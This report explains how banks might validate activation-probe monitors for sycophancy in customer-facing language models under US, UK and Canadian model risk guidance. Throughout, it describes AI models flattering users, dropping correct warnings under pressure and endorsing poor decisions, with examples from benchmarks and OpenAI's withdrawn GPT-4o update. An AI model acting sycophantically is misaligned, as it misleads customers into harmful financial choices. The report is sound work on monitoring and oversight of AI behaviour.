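# Validating Activation Monitors for Sycophancy and Similar Traits Under Model Risk Management Standards

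## What activation monitors and model risk management are

An activation monitor uses the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text to score some trait of the model's behaviour, such as sycophancy or deception. If the score passes a set level, the monitor raises an alarm. Model risk management is the discipline banks use to decide whether they can rely on a quantitative model, such as one that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Activation monitors come from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, while model risk management comes from bank supervision. Both become relevant when a bank deploys a language model to its customers and proposes to use an activation monitor as a safeguard.

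### From text to alarm

A language model works on text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It first converts every token into a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to several thousand entries, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, so that the vector for "charge" in a question about a mortgage comes to reflect the mortgage and not a phone battery. A small neural network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. In the standard design neither step overwrites the vector: each adds its result to what was already there. In Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, the computation appears as a running sum:

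h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ

Here h(ℓ) is the token's vector after layer ℓ, and h(0) is its vector before the first layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one of those tokens, adds it to the text and runs again.

The intermediate vectors are called activations. Engineers don't assign meanings to the individual numbers, which result from training, and a printed vector is just a long list of decimals. But researchers have found that fairly simple statistics can extract a good deal of information from activations about the text and the reply the model is producing.

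The usual tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of the model being monitored. To build a probe for sycophancy, a researcher collects replies, has each one labelled as sycophantic or not, runs the conversations through the model and saves the activations at a chosen layer. The researcher then trains the classifier to predict the labels from the activations. In its simplest form, the classifier multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the further a reply's activations lie along it, the higher the score. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used simple probes like this to look for the parts of a model where sycophancy shows up.

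In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained such probes on two open models, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each model and each of two kinds of sycophancy, they assembled 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations and saved the activations at the last token. On test conversations of the same kind, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen sycophantic example scores higher than a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

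Fitting a classifier is one way to find a direction. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) uses a more direct method, which subtracts a model's activations when its replies do not show a trait from its activations when they do. It applies this method to sycophancy and other traits in two small open models. The activations moved along the resulting direction before the model had written anything, so the score gave some indication of how the model would reply.

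Cost is the most practical reason to monitor activations when the reply's text is also available. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a second language model to check every exchange can double the bill. A probe adds only a little arithmetic because it uses activations the monitored model has already computed. In their tests, probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language-model classifiers. Activations might also carry signs of bad behaviour that the text lacks, but when Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this on sycophancy in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, they found only a modest advantage from the original activations.

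The probe outputs a number, so someone has to choose the threshold at which the monitor flags a reply. If scores run from 0 to 1, a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 will flag few replies and may miss many sycophantic ones. With a threshold of 0.5, it will catch more of them but also flag more replies that were merely polite. Unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error, so whoever sets it has to decide which kind is worse.

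Google has already deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini, its main language model, to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. This is quite different from the use a bank would have in mind, because the probes that Kramár and colleagues describe score users' requests, while sycophancy is a fault in the model's answers.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users instead of being accurate or serving their interests. For example, a customer wants to pay off a fixed-rate mortgage two years early, and the bank's assistant correctly warns of an early-repayment charge. The customer insists that the deal has none, and the assistant replies that the customer is right.

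Baez and colleagues call this pattern factual sycophancy, because the model first corrects a false claim and then accepts it under pressure. The customer is harmed when they repay the loan and then find a charge on the final statement. Such replies are hard to detect in bulk because customers who push back are sometimes correct, and then the assistant should give way.

### Model risk management

US bank supervisors were writing about model risk by 2000, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the bulletin *Model Validation*. The bulletin describes several cases in which decision makers relied on wrong estimates of prices or exposures, or read too much into a model's results, with serious consequences for the bank's profits and reputation. In many more cases, according to the bulletin, a bank escaped large losses only by luck.

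Even so, banks often did little to manage model risk. According to *The beginning of the end for footloose modelling*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, banks used to have a handful of validators who signed off individual models, traders often controlled the models they used, and model risk did not usually reach the board.

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk management. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Earlier documents had dealt mainly with validation. The guidance itself, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), also covered how banks build, use and govern models. In *Managing explanations*, a paper on explaining AI models to regulators, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) found guidelines of this type in only a few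 countries, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. All of the guidelines they reviewed covered validation. The US agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) kept the basic vocabulary.

In 2011 the agencies defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. In 2026 they narrowed the definition to financial consequences. A model can contain an error in its data, mathematics or code. A sound model can also cause harm if the bank applies it to something its developers never had in mind. For example, a probe trained on short chats about mortgages might work well on such chats, but a bank that used it on long complaints about pensions would be taking on model risk even if nobody had made a mistake in building it.

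Validation means finding out whether a model performs as expected and where its limits are. Its three components are easiest to see in the credit score, a model that every bank has.

- **Conceptual soundness** is about whether the model's design, assumptions and data justify the intended use. A validator would ask why these particular facts about an applicant should predict default, and whether the borrowers in the training data resemble the people now applying.
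- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. Did the applicants with poor scores default more often than those with good ones, and by about as much as the model predicted?
- **Ongoing monitoring** means regular checks that the model still works once it is in use, because products, customers and markets change.

The word "monitoring" can be confusing here because bank guidance uses it to mean people checking on a model over time. An activation monitor would be one of the things they check.

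Outcomes analysis will also be harder for an activation monitor than for a credit score. A bank routinely records defaults, but it has no such record of which replies were sycophantic. Customers who were told what they wanted to hear are also unlikely to complain, at least until the charge arrives. Someone therefore has to read and judge the replies before the bank can compare the monitor's scores with outcomes.

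This work is worth little without what the agencies call effective challenge, meaning critical review by informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch date has the wrong incentives. One who has never trained a classifier will struggle to criticise a probe, and one whose objections management can ignore has no influence. The 2026 text instead lists expertise, independence and organisational standing, which amount to much the same thing.

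Validators should match their effort to the model's materiality, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output and what the bank uses it for. A model that decides who gets a mortgage needs more validation than one that sorts internal mail.

### The monitored model, the monitor and the control

This report discusses three objects that are easy to confuse, and people often cite evidence about one as if it were about another.

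The monitored model is the language model that writes the replies. The monitor consists of a probe, a threshold and the software that connects them, and it turns the model's activations into a score and an alarm. In banking, a control is a measure the bank relies on to prevent, detect or correct a harmful event. Here, the control is the monitor plus the action its alarm triggers, because an alarm alone does not prevent or correct such an event.

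The same monitor can give customers very different protection depending on what happens when it flags a reply. Barez and colleagues sketch a monitor for dangerous content whose alarm pauses the model mid-reply, records what happened and calls for human review. A bank could likewise hold a flagged reply until a member of staff has read it. It could instead send the reply and follow up with a correction the next day, or just add the flag to a count in a monthly report.

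So a good monitor can be part of a useless control. If it flags nine in ten sycophantic replies but nobody reads the alarms, it will do well in tests without helping customers. A bank that sees few alarms may also be wrong to conclude that its assistant is rarely sycophantic, because a weak monitor would raise few alarms too.

### The bank's assistant

A hypothetical bank has a customer assistant, built on a language model, that sends 100,000 replies a month. Of these, 1,000 (1%, or about 33 a day) are sycophantic and the other 99,000 are acceptable. Reading every reply by hand is unrealistic because, at one minute each, it would take nearly 1,700 hours a month, or roughly ten people working full time. The bank has an activation monitor that scores every reply, and it wants to rely on the monitor to catch the 1,000 sycophantic ones. This example assumes that the bank, or a supplier acting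 for it, can access the language model's activations, which the monitor needs.

The 1% is an assumption, chosen partly because it makes the arithmetic easy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of roughly 38,000 conversations in which people had asked Claude what they should do in their own lives, and in 18% of those where the user pushed back. About one in nine of the conversations concerned personal finance. But these are rates per conversation, and a conversation may contain many replies. A bank's assistant will also spend much of its time on card limits and opening hours, where there is little opportunity for flattery. One reply in a hundred therefore seems a fair guess. The real figure at a given bank could be several times higher or lower, and the bank will not know until someone has labelled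 a sample.

Suppose the bank's developers take the monitor to a validator with a result like the one from Baez and colleagues, an AUROC above 0.90 on conversations of which half were sycophantic. The result is real, but in the bank's traffic only one reply in a hundred is sycophantic, and the conversations are with its own customers about its own products. The validator's decision matters because a bank that trusts its monitor will probably have staff read fewer replies. If the monitor then misses most of the 1,000 sycophantic replies, customers could end up worse off than if the bank had never installed it. The validator therefore has to decide what evidence would justify relying on the monitor.

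## Which supervisory standards apply to a monitor

The amount of evidence the validator should ask for depends partly on whether bank supervisors would regard the monitor as a model. UK supervisors almost certainly would. The US position is less clear because an activation monitor is a simple statistical model that works only when attached to a generative model, the kind that writes the assistant's replies. In April 2026, the US agencies excluded generative AI from their model risk guidance but kept simpler statistical AI in it.

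### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. The OCC sent the guidance to its banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-13. In the same bulletin, the OCC withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models and the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook, so validators have less official detail to work from than they had a year ago.

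SR 26-2 defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex". SR 26-2 excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. A program that blocks a card after three wrong PINs is therefore not a model, but a system that estimates the chance of fraud from a customer's spending usually is.

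In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance, describing both as "novel and rapidly evolving." Generative AI produces new content, such as text, and agentic AI carries out tasks with some independence. The guidance still covers other AI, so it applies to a neural network that scores loan applications but not to the bank's assistant. For anything the guidance doesn't cover, the agencies leave the bank to determine appropriate controls through its own risk management.

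Commentators disagree about how much the exclusion matters. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that the agencies left these tools out because no fixed framework could keep up with them, and that banks still have to govern them. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, also in American Banker, is more critical, saying that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. Both seem right, since the bank still has to control its assistant but has no agreed standard for telling whether it has done enough.

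In April 2026, the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request asks banks and others for their views and often comes before new guidance. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have issued it.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. They add that it may be relevant to a smaller bank with a lot of exposure to model risk, either because it uses many complex models or because it has moved beyond traditional community banking. One chatbot with a probe attached would probably not be enough to make the guidance relevant to a small bank. Under its own rule on guidance, the OCC can use numerical thresholds to show which banks a text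 is meant for, but it aims to avoid bright lines in describing what banks should do. The $30 billion threshold therefore does not strictly exempt smaller banks or impose a new legal duty on larger ones.

SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. Such criticism usually takes the form of a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that a bank's management must address. An examiner should not issue one merely because the bank has no validation report for its monitor.

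In another footnote, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. An unsafe or unsound practice is, roughly, imprudent conduct that exposes a bank to abnormal losses. Suppose the bank let go most of the staff who read the assistant's replies, relied on a monitor nobody had tested, and then had to compensate thousands of customers. Examiners could object to that, even though they could not object to the missing report on its own. Consumer law applies in any case. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that a mortgage has no early-repayment charge, the bank cannot defend itself by citing the scope of SR 26-2.

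### Is the monitor a model of its own?

Most of the American definition fits a probe easily. The activations are the input data, and the weights come from statistical training. The score is a quantitative estimate of how likely a reply is to be sycophantic, or at least a way of ranking replies.

Only the word "complex" raises doubt about whether a monitor counts as a model. Once trained, the simplest kind of probe is just a weighted sum, which a spreadsheet could calculate. But so is a traditional credit scorecard, and the OCC was already calling credit scores models in 1997. Both should be validated because their weights are estimated from data and may be wrong. The method in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* is a less clear case, since it needs little more than averages and a subtraction. But those averages come from a sample of replies, so a poor sample will produce an inaccurate direction.

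The footnote on AI seems to point the same way. A probe writes no text and takes no action, so it is neither generative nor agentic. It also has its own training data, developers and ways of failing. The bank could replace the probe without changing the assistant, or raise the probe's threshold and halve the number of alarms without changing any reply. If the bank's model inventory, its central record of the models it uses, lists only the assistant, the bank may not assign anyone to test the probe.

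There is also a reasonable case that a probe falls within the agencies' exclusion of generative models. Unlike a credit model, which takes in facts about the world such as income and missed payments, a probe takes in a language model's intermediate calculations, so a validator has to study the excluded model to check the quality of those inputs. The probe is also very small compared with the language model. For Gemma-3-12B-IT, one of the models that Baez and colleagues tested, a simple probe would have a few thousand weights, against roughly 12 billion in the language model. One could fairly call it a small extra layer that produces an alarm. The agencies' definition of a model also extends to a "system", and the obvious system here is the assistant together with its safeguards, which is generative.

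The probe's dependence on the language model mainly shows that a validator should test the probe with one particular version of the assistant. It is a weak reason for not testing the probe at all. Banks often feed one model's output into another, such as an unemployment forecast into a loan-loss forecast, and still validate both. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies treat "interactions and dependencies among models" as something banks should assess, and do not suggest that a dependent model stops being a model.

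The argument for validating the whole system together is stronger when the bank buys an assistant with a built-in filter that it can neither inspect nor adjust, because the bank then has little to validate separately. Vendor models are still subject to model risk management, and the US agencies are also revising their general guidance on suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). If the bank's own developers trained the probe and can change it, there is clearly a better case for treating it as a separate model than as part of the whole system.

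If that is right, the exclusion gives a bank that wants to avoid validation work a reason to use an LLM judge instead of a probe. An LLM judge is a second language model that reads each reply and grades it. Because it is a generative model, it would presumably fall outside SR 26-2, while the probe would remain covered. But the judge would cost much more to run for the same job, and its verdicts would probably be no easier to explain. The agencies are unlikely to have intended this, and a sensible validator would ask for similar evidence about either monitor.

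No regulator has issued a well-known ruling on this point. Neither the agencies' definition nor the footnote addresses a non-generative component attached to a generative system. The guidance is not enforceable, so a bank that misclassifies the monitor has not broken a rule. But the classification affects who has to test the monitor, how thoroughly, and whether anyone outside the development team looks at it. The bank can settle these matters by entering the monitor in its inventory as a separate model and recording which version of the assistant supplies its inputs.

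### The OCC's framework for examiners

The assistant has had its own supervisory text since 4 November 2026, at least at national banks. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54, announced a framework to help the agency's examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, including in customer service.

The OCC took the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, from Executive Order 14434 and uses it for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. A system does not have to be cleverer than people to qualify, and the legal definition is broad enough that it probably covers a probe with a few thousand weights.

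The change of name leaves open whether the monitor is a model. In a footnote, the OCC repeats that the principles of Bulletin 2026-13 apply to SI that is neither generative nor agentic, and says the new framework is more applicable to generative and agentic SI. An examiner could therefore encounter the same monitor twice, as a statistical model under the April guidance and as a safeguard on the assistant under the November framework. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk, so they should look at how the assistant adds to risks the bank already manages, such as operational and compliance risk.

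The framework is permissive on model risk. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some model risk principles may be instructive for developing, validating and monitoring SI. A bank may adjust the frequency and independence of this work to the consequences of failure and how quickly the system changes. It may also consider non-determinism (the same question can produce different answers) and the system's reliance on outside suppliers who keep updating their models. All of these factors apply to the assistant. Validating the monitor only once, before launch, is therefore unlikely to be enough, because a supplier can change the activations even if the bank leaves the probe unchanged.

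The passages on performance monitoring are more useful to a validator. As Morrison Foerster summarise them, a bank may track both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Averages would hide sycophancy almost completely. In the example, 99% of the assistant's replies are acceptable, but the remaining 1% amounts to 12,000 sycophantic replies a year. According to the OCC, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may also depend on materiality.

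The framework also distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. With a human "in the loop", someone reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. With a human "on the loop", someone watches the system and can step in. If a bank's monitor holds flagged replies for staff to read, a human is in the loop only for those replies. The rest go straight to customers, including any sycophantic replies the monitor missed. A validator should not count human review as a second, independent safeguard when staff see only the replies the monitor flags.

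The OCC suggests that banks grade a system's risk more by the consequences of failure and how much they have delegated to the system than by its sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. By the same reasoning, the bank cannot dismiss its monitor as minor just because it is a weighted sum.

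None of this binds the bank. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and that the document creates no new supervisory expectations. The framework is best read as a list of things an examiner might ask about. Regulators were already asking about AI during routine examinations before it appeared, according to a Reuters report relayed in June by PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

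State examiners may ask a bank well below the $30 billion mark the same questions about its monitor, even if SR 26-2 was not meant for banks that size. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that state examiners may use.

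### The United Kingdom and Canada

British and Canadian supervisors have avoided most of this puzzle by defining models more broadly.

In the UK, the main text is Supervisory Statement SS1/23, published in 2023 by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's banking supervisor. It took effect in May 2024 for UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The PRA's definition of a model covers qualitative as well as quantitative outputs and does not exclude generative AI. The assistant turns a customer's question into text, so it can be a model, and so can the monitor. A validator might be unsure whether to list them as one model or two, but someone would have to validate the probe either way.

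A British bank would also gain less from arguing over the word "complex". The PRA asks firms to consider applying the relevant parts of their model risk framework even to rule-based methods that fall outside the definition of a model, if those methods materially affect business decisions.

The PRA wants firms to rate each model by its materiality and complexity, and a model that people find hard to interpret or explain can count as more complex. A validator can calculate exactly how much each of several thousand activations added to a probe's score. But the activations have no names, so a reviewer can't use the calculation to explain why a reply about an early-repayment charge scored 0.93 when a similar one scored 0.40. A credit scorecard with 20 named inputs is also a weighted sum, but it is explainable in a way that a probe is not.

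The PRA expects validation to provide ongoing, independent challenge to how a firm develops and uses a model, and it wants a named senior manager to be responsible for the whole framework. These expectations are firmer than the American text, in which the agencies treat the rigour of the review as more important than the bank's organisational structure. The PRA has continued to discuss AI and model risk with firms, including at a roundtable in October 2025.

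Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline will take effect on 1 May 2027 and will apply to insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, so whether a Canadian bank's monitor belongs to a generative system will not affect whether the guideline covers it.

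Like the PRA, OSFI expects the depth of validation to match the model's risk, and it says poor explainability can make AI riskier. It also lists a model's autonomy and its effects on customers among the factors a bank can use to rate that risk. Customer effects are particularly relevant to a sycophancy monitor because a sycophantic reply that the monitor misses mostly harms the customer.

A bank that operates in all three countries will probably find it simplest to treat the monitor as a model everywhere. It will still have to decide how demanding the validation should be, since none of these supervisors specifies how many sycophantic replies a monitor may miss.

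### How material is the bank's monitor?

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies divide materiality into exposure, which is how much depends on the model's output, and purpose. A bank can often measure exposure, for instance by portfolio size, while purpose is a matter of judgement. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally rank higher than models that do neither.

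The same probe with the same threshold can therefore be trivial at one bank and important at another. Suppose that before adopting the monitor, staff at the example bank read 10,000 randomly chosen replies a month, a tenth of the total. At a minute each, this takes about 167 hours, or one full-time job. The table gives a reasonable rating for each of four ways to use the monitor. The three grades are illustrative because the agencies let banks design their own scales.

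| What the bank does with the scores | Exposure | Purpose | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a count of flags in a monthly report, while staff go on reading the random sample | None of the 100,000 replies depends on a score | Background information | Low |
| Uses the scores to pick which 10,000 replies staff read | The scores decide which replies get a human check | Finding mistakes to correct | Medium |
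| Holds flagged replies for staff and stops the random sample | The scores decide which replies reach customers unread | Main protection against sycophancy | High |
| Lets the assistant discuss mortgage repayment only because the monitor is running | As above, plus the mortgages involved | Condition for offering the service | High |

The step from low to medium matters even though staff read 10,000 replies either way, because it changes which replies they read. With a random sample, every sycophantic reply has a one-in-ten chance of being read, whatever form the sycophancy takes. Suppose the monitor misses one form, such as giving in to customers about pension rules, and that this form accounts for 200 of the 1,000 sycophantic replies each month. Staff reading a random sample would see about 20 of them, enough for somebody to notice a pattern. If the scores decide what staff read and these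 replies all score low, staff will see none, and the bank will have lost its best means of discovering the problem. If it kept a random sample of 1,000 replies as a precaution, it would expect to see only two of them a month.

A bank could object that even the high ratings are exaggerated, and the dollar amounts partly support this. If 50 customers a month repay a mortgage early because of a sycophantic reply, and each faces an unexpected charge of $2,000, they lose $1.2 million a year. That is 0.004% of the assets of a $30 billion bank, and the customers bear the loss unless they complain and the bank reimburses them. Since the agencies now define model risk in terms of financial consequences, a bank that measured exposure only in dollars could call the monitor immaterial in all four rows.

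That reading would be too narrow, because the agencies describe exposure as the significance of the output to business decisions and give portfolio size only as one example of a measure. In the third row, the monitor makes 100,000 such decisions a month about what customers may read unchecked. Purpose also matters, and a bank that relies on a monitor to keep its statements to customers accurate is using it partly to meet its legal obligations. Still, the dollar figure suggests that the monitor doesn't need the treatment a large bank gives to the models behind its capital requirements.

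Even for immaterial models, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggest tracking performance and the conditions under which the model could become material. At this bank, the main condition is how many replies people still read. Reliance on the monitor can grow without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the monthly count looks reassuring for half a year, the employee who reads the random sample leaves, and the manager sees no need for a replacement. The monitor has then moved from the first row of the table to close to the third, with no change to its code and no new validation.

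The agencies recommend further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose. To apply this, the bank could list, when it first deploys the monitor, the changes that would trigger a new rating. The list should include any cut in the random sample and any plan to hold replies or to let the assistant answer questions on a new product. To check the rating later, the validator would learn more from the reviewers' rota than from the probe.

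## Defining sycophancy and labelling examples

The bank needs a written statement of the monitor's purpose before anyone tests it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC called for model development to begin with a clear statement of purpose, so that the model would suit its intended use. "Detects sycophancy" is too vague, because two developers could interpret it differently, collect different training examples and build monitors that flag different replies.

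Loan defaults are easier to label than sycophantic replies. Banks usually treat a loan as in default once a payment is 90 days late, so two employees looking at the same account will nearly always agree. To label a reply as sycophantic, someone may need to know whether it was true, what the assistant would have said if the customer had offered no opinion, and whether the customer gave the assistant a good reason to change its answer, and the reply itself often contains none of this information.

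### Four behaviours with one name

Researchers use the word for several behaviours, and at least four could occur at the bank.

| Behaviour | Example | What a labeller has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer under pressure | The assistant warns of an early-repayment charge, then withdraws the warning when the customer insists there is none | The mortgage terms and the earlier replies |
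| Endorsing a false premise | A customer asks how to invest the money they will save by repaying early, and the assistant answers without mentioning that the charge exceeds the saving | The mortgage terms, and what the question assumes |
| Excessive praise | The assistant calls an ordinary savings plan brilliant | How good the plan is |
| Validating a poor decision | A customer wants to put their emergency savings into one company's shares, and the assistant tells them to trust their instincts | The customer's circumstances, and what counts as sensible |

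Staff can settle the two mortgage cases by looking up the terms, but no document defines how much praise is too much, and two competent advisers might disagree about the shares.

Even for factual claims, a model that agrees with a mistaken customer isn't always being sycophantic, because it may not know the right answer. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, count a reply as sycophantic agreement only if the model repeats a false claim and is known to answer correctly when nobody suggests an answer. This distinction is useful to researchers but won't matter to a customer who faces an unexpected charge. The bank could reasonably limit the monitor to sycophancy, as long as another check catches ordinary factual errors.

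Politeness can also be mislabelled as sycophancy. An assistant can sympathise with a customer who has missed a payment and still say that a fee applies. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores conversations twice, once for sycophancy and once for whether the model responds suitably to what the user has shared about their feelings and situation. All eight current models tested became less sycophantic when told to put accuracy first, but most also became noticeably colder. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios before the instruction and 7.4% after it, while its failure rate on the other score rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A bank that labelled every kind word as sycophancy would push its assistant towards the same coldness.

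### What the benchmarks measure

Published sycophancy rates are hard to compare because benchmarks count different behaviours as sycophancy. *SycEval* tested three older models on mathematics and medical questions and found sycophancy in 58.19% of cases. The model changed to a correct answer in 43.52% of cases and to a wrong one in 14.66%. Both changes may show the model deferring to the user, but only a change to a wrong answer harms a customer. A monitor trained on these labels would mostly learn to flag an assistant for accepting a valid correction.

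The FIGS benchmark avoids this by also counting a refusal to accept good evidence as a failure. A language model plays the user over five exchanges, repeating requests and pushing back in response to what the tested model writes. The eight models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the 390 sycophancy scenarios. The most common failure was giving way to pressure, which happened in 33% of scenarios on average, while undeserved praise or blame appeared in 16%. Pulipaka and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, so a bank shouldn't expect rates like these in its own traffic.

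Other benchmarks each focus on one form of sycophancy. SYCON Bench measures how quickly and how often a model changes its position under sustained pressure, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) study personal advice, where there is often no correct answer. Their benchmark, ELEPHANT, covers five ways of protecting a user's self-image, including reassuring them without criticism, accepting a doubtful assumption and endorsing bad conduct. Some of its questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. On average, eight models cleared 42% of the people the forum had judged at fault.

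ELEPHANT compares models with people, so its labels are poorly suited to the bank's monitor, which has to judge one reply at a time. *Social Sycophancy* reports that models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, against 60% for humans. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applied a GPT-4o judge with ELEPHANT's rubrics to the human replies, and the judge marked 63.3% of them as accepting the framing. The label therefore can't show that a particular reply was excessive, though it is informative for comparing rates over thousands of replies.

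### Do the forms occur together?

There is fairly weak evidence that a model that flatters also gives in under pressure. If it does, the bank could perhaps use one general monitor. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people rate chatbot conversations and found three related components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Agreement and obsequiousness had correlations of 0.61 and 0.49 in two samples, so each explained between a quarter and just over a third of the variation in the other. Excitement was less closely related to both, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.37. The correlations may be lower in ordinary traffic, because in both samples the researchers had instructed some chatbots to be agreeable and flattering and others to challenge the user.

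Model rankings also change with the form of sycophancy tested. Cheng and colleagues found Gemini the least sycophantic of their models, while *SycEval* had ranked it the most sycophantic. The comparison is weakened by a difference in versions, since one study used Gemini 1.5 Flash and the other used Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The forms of sycophancy look even more separate in a model's activations. Vennemeyer and colleagues computed directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. In the early layers of the main model they studied, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction, but by layer 25 their directions were nearly unrelated. The praise direction was largely separate from both in every layer. The examples were simple sums and facts with praise added artificially, so the separation may be less clear in real conversations. Still, a validator shouldn't assume that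 a probe trained on flattery will detect a withdrawn warning.

A high correlation can also come from the judge. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.40 between sycophancy and inaccuracy in Gemini models, but cautions that one LLM judge produced both scores in a single call. Rehani and colleagues' results suggest this is a real danger. Human raters saw a modest difference of about half a standard deviation in excitement between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots. Three LLM judges, rating conversations from the same pool, put the difference at more than three and a half. The LLM judges may have formed one overall impression and applied it to every question.

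### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company released a model without testing it for sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

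OpenAI had combined several changes in the update, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy and released the update based on the user results.

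The main lesson for the bank is that customer satisfaction scores can be misleading labels. People often like being agreed with, so a developer who treats well-rated replies as good ones could include the worst sycophantic replies among the examples of acceptable behaviour. Developers might still be drawn to these scores because they are plentiful and inexpensive to collect.

### Human raters, LLM judges and paired prompts

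An alternative is to have people read the replies. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the studies it reviewed had measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. Human labellers also disagree. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), three of the paper's authors labelled the same 300 replies according to whether each suggested that the user had done something wrong, and on average they agreed with one another 75.2% of the time.

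Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which allows for the matches that would occur by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Correcting for chance matters a great deal when a trait is rare. Suppose two employees each label 20 of 1,000 replies as sycophantic, but only 10 of their choices overlap. They agree on 980 replies, or 98%. If each had picked 20 replies at random, they would still have agreed on about 96%, so their kappa is only 0.49. A validator who sees "98% agreement" in the monitor's documentation should ask for the kappa.

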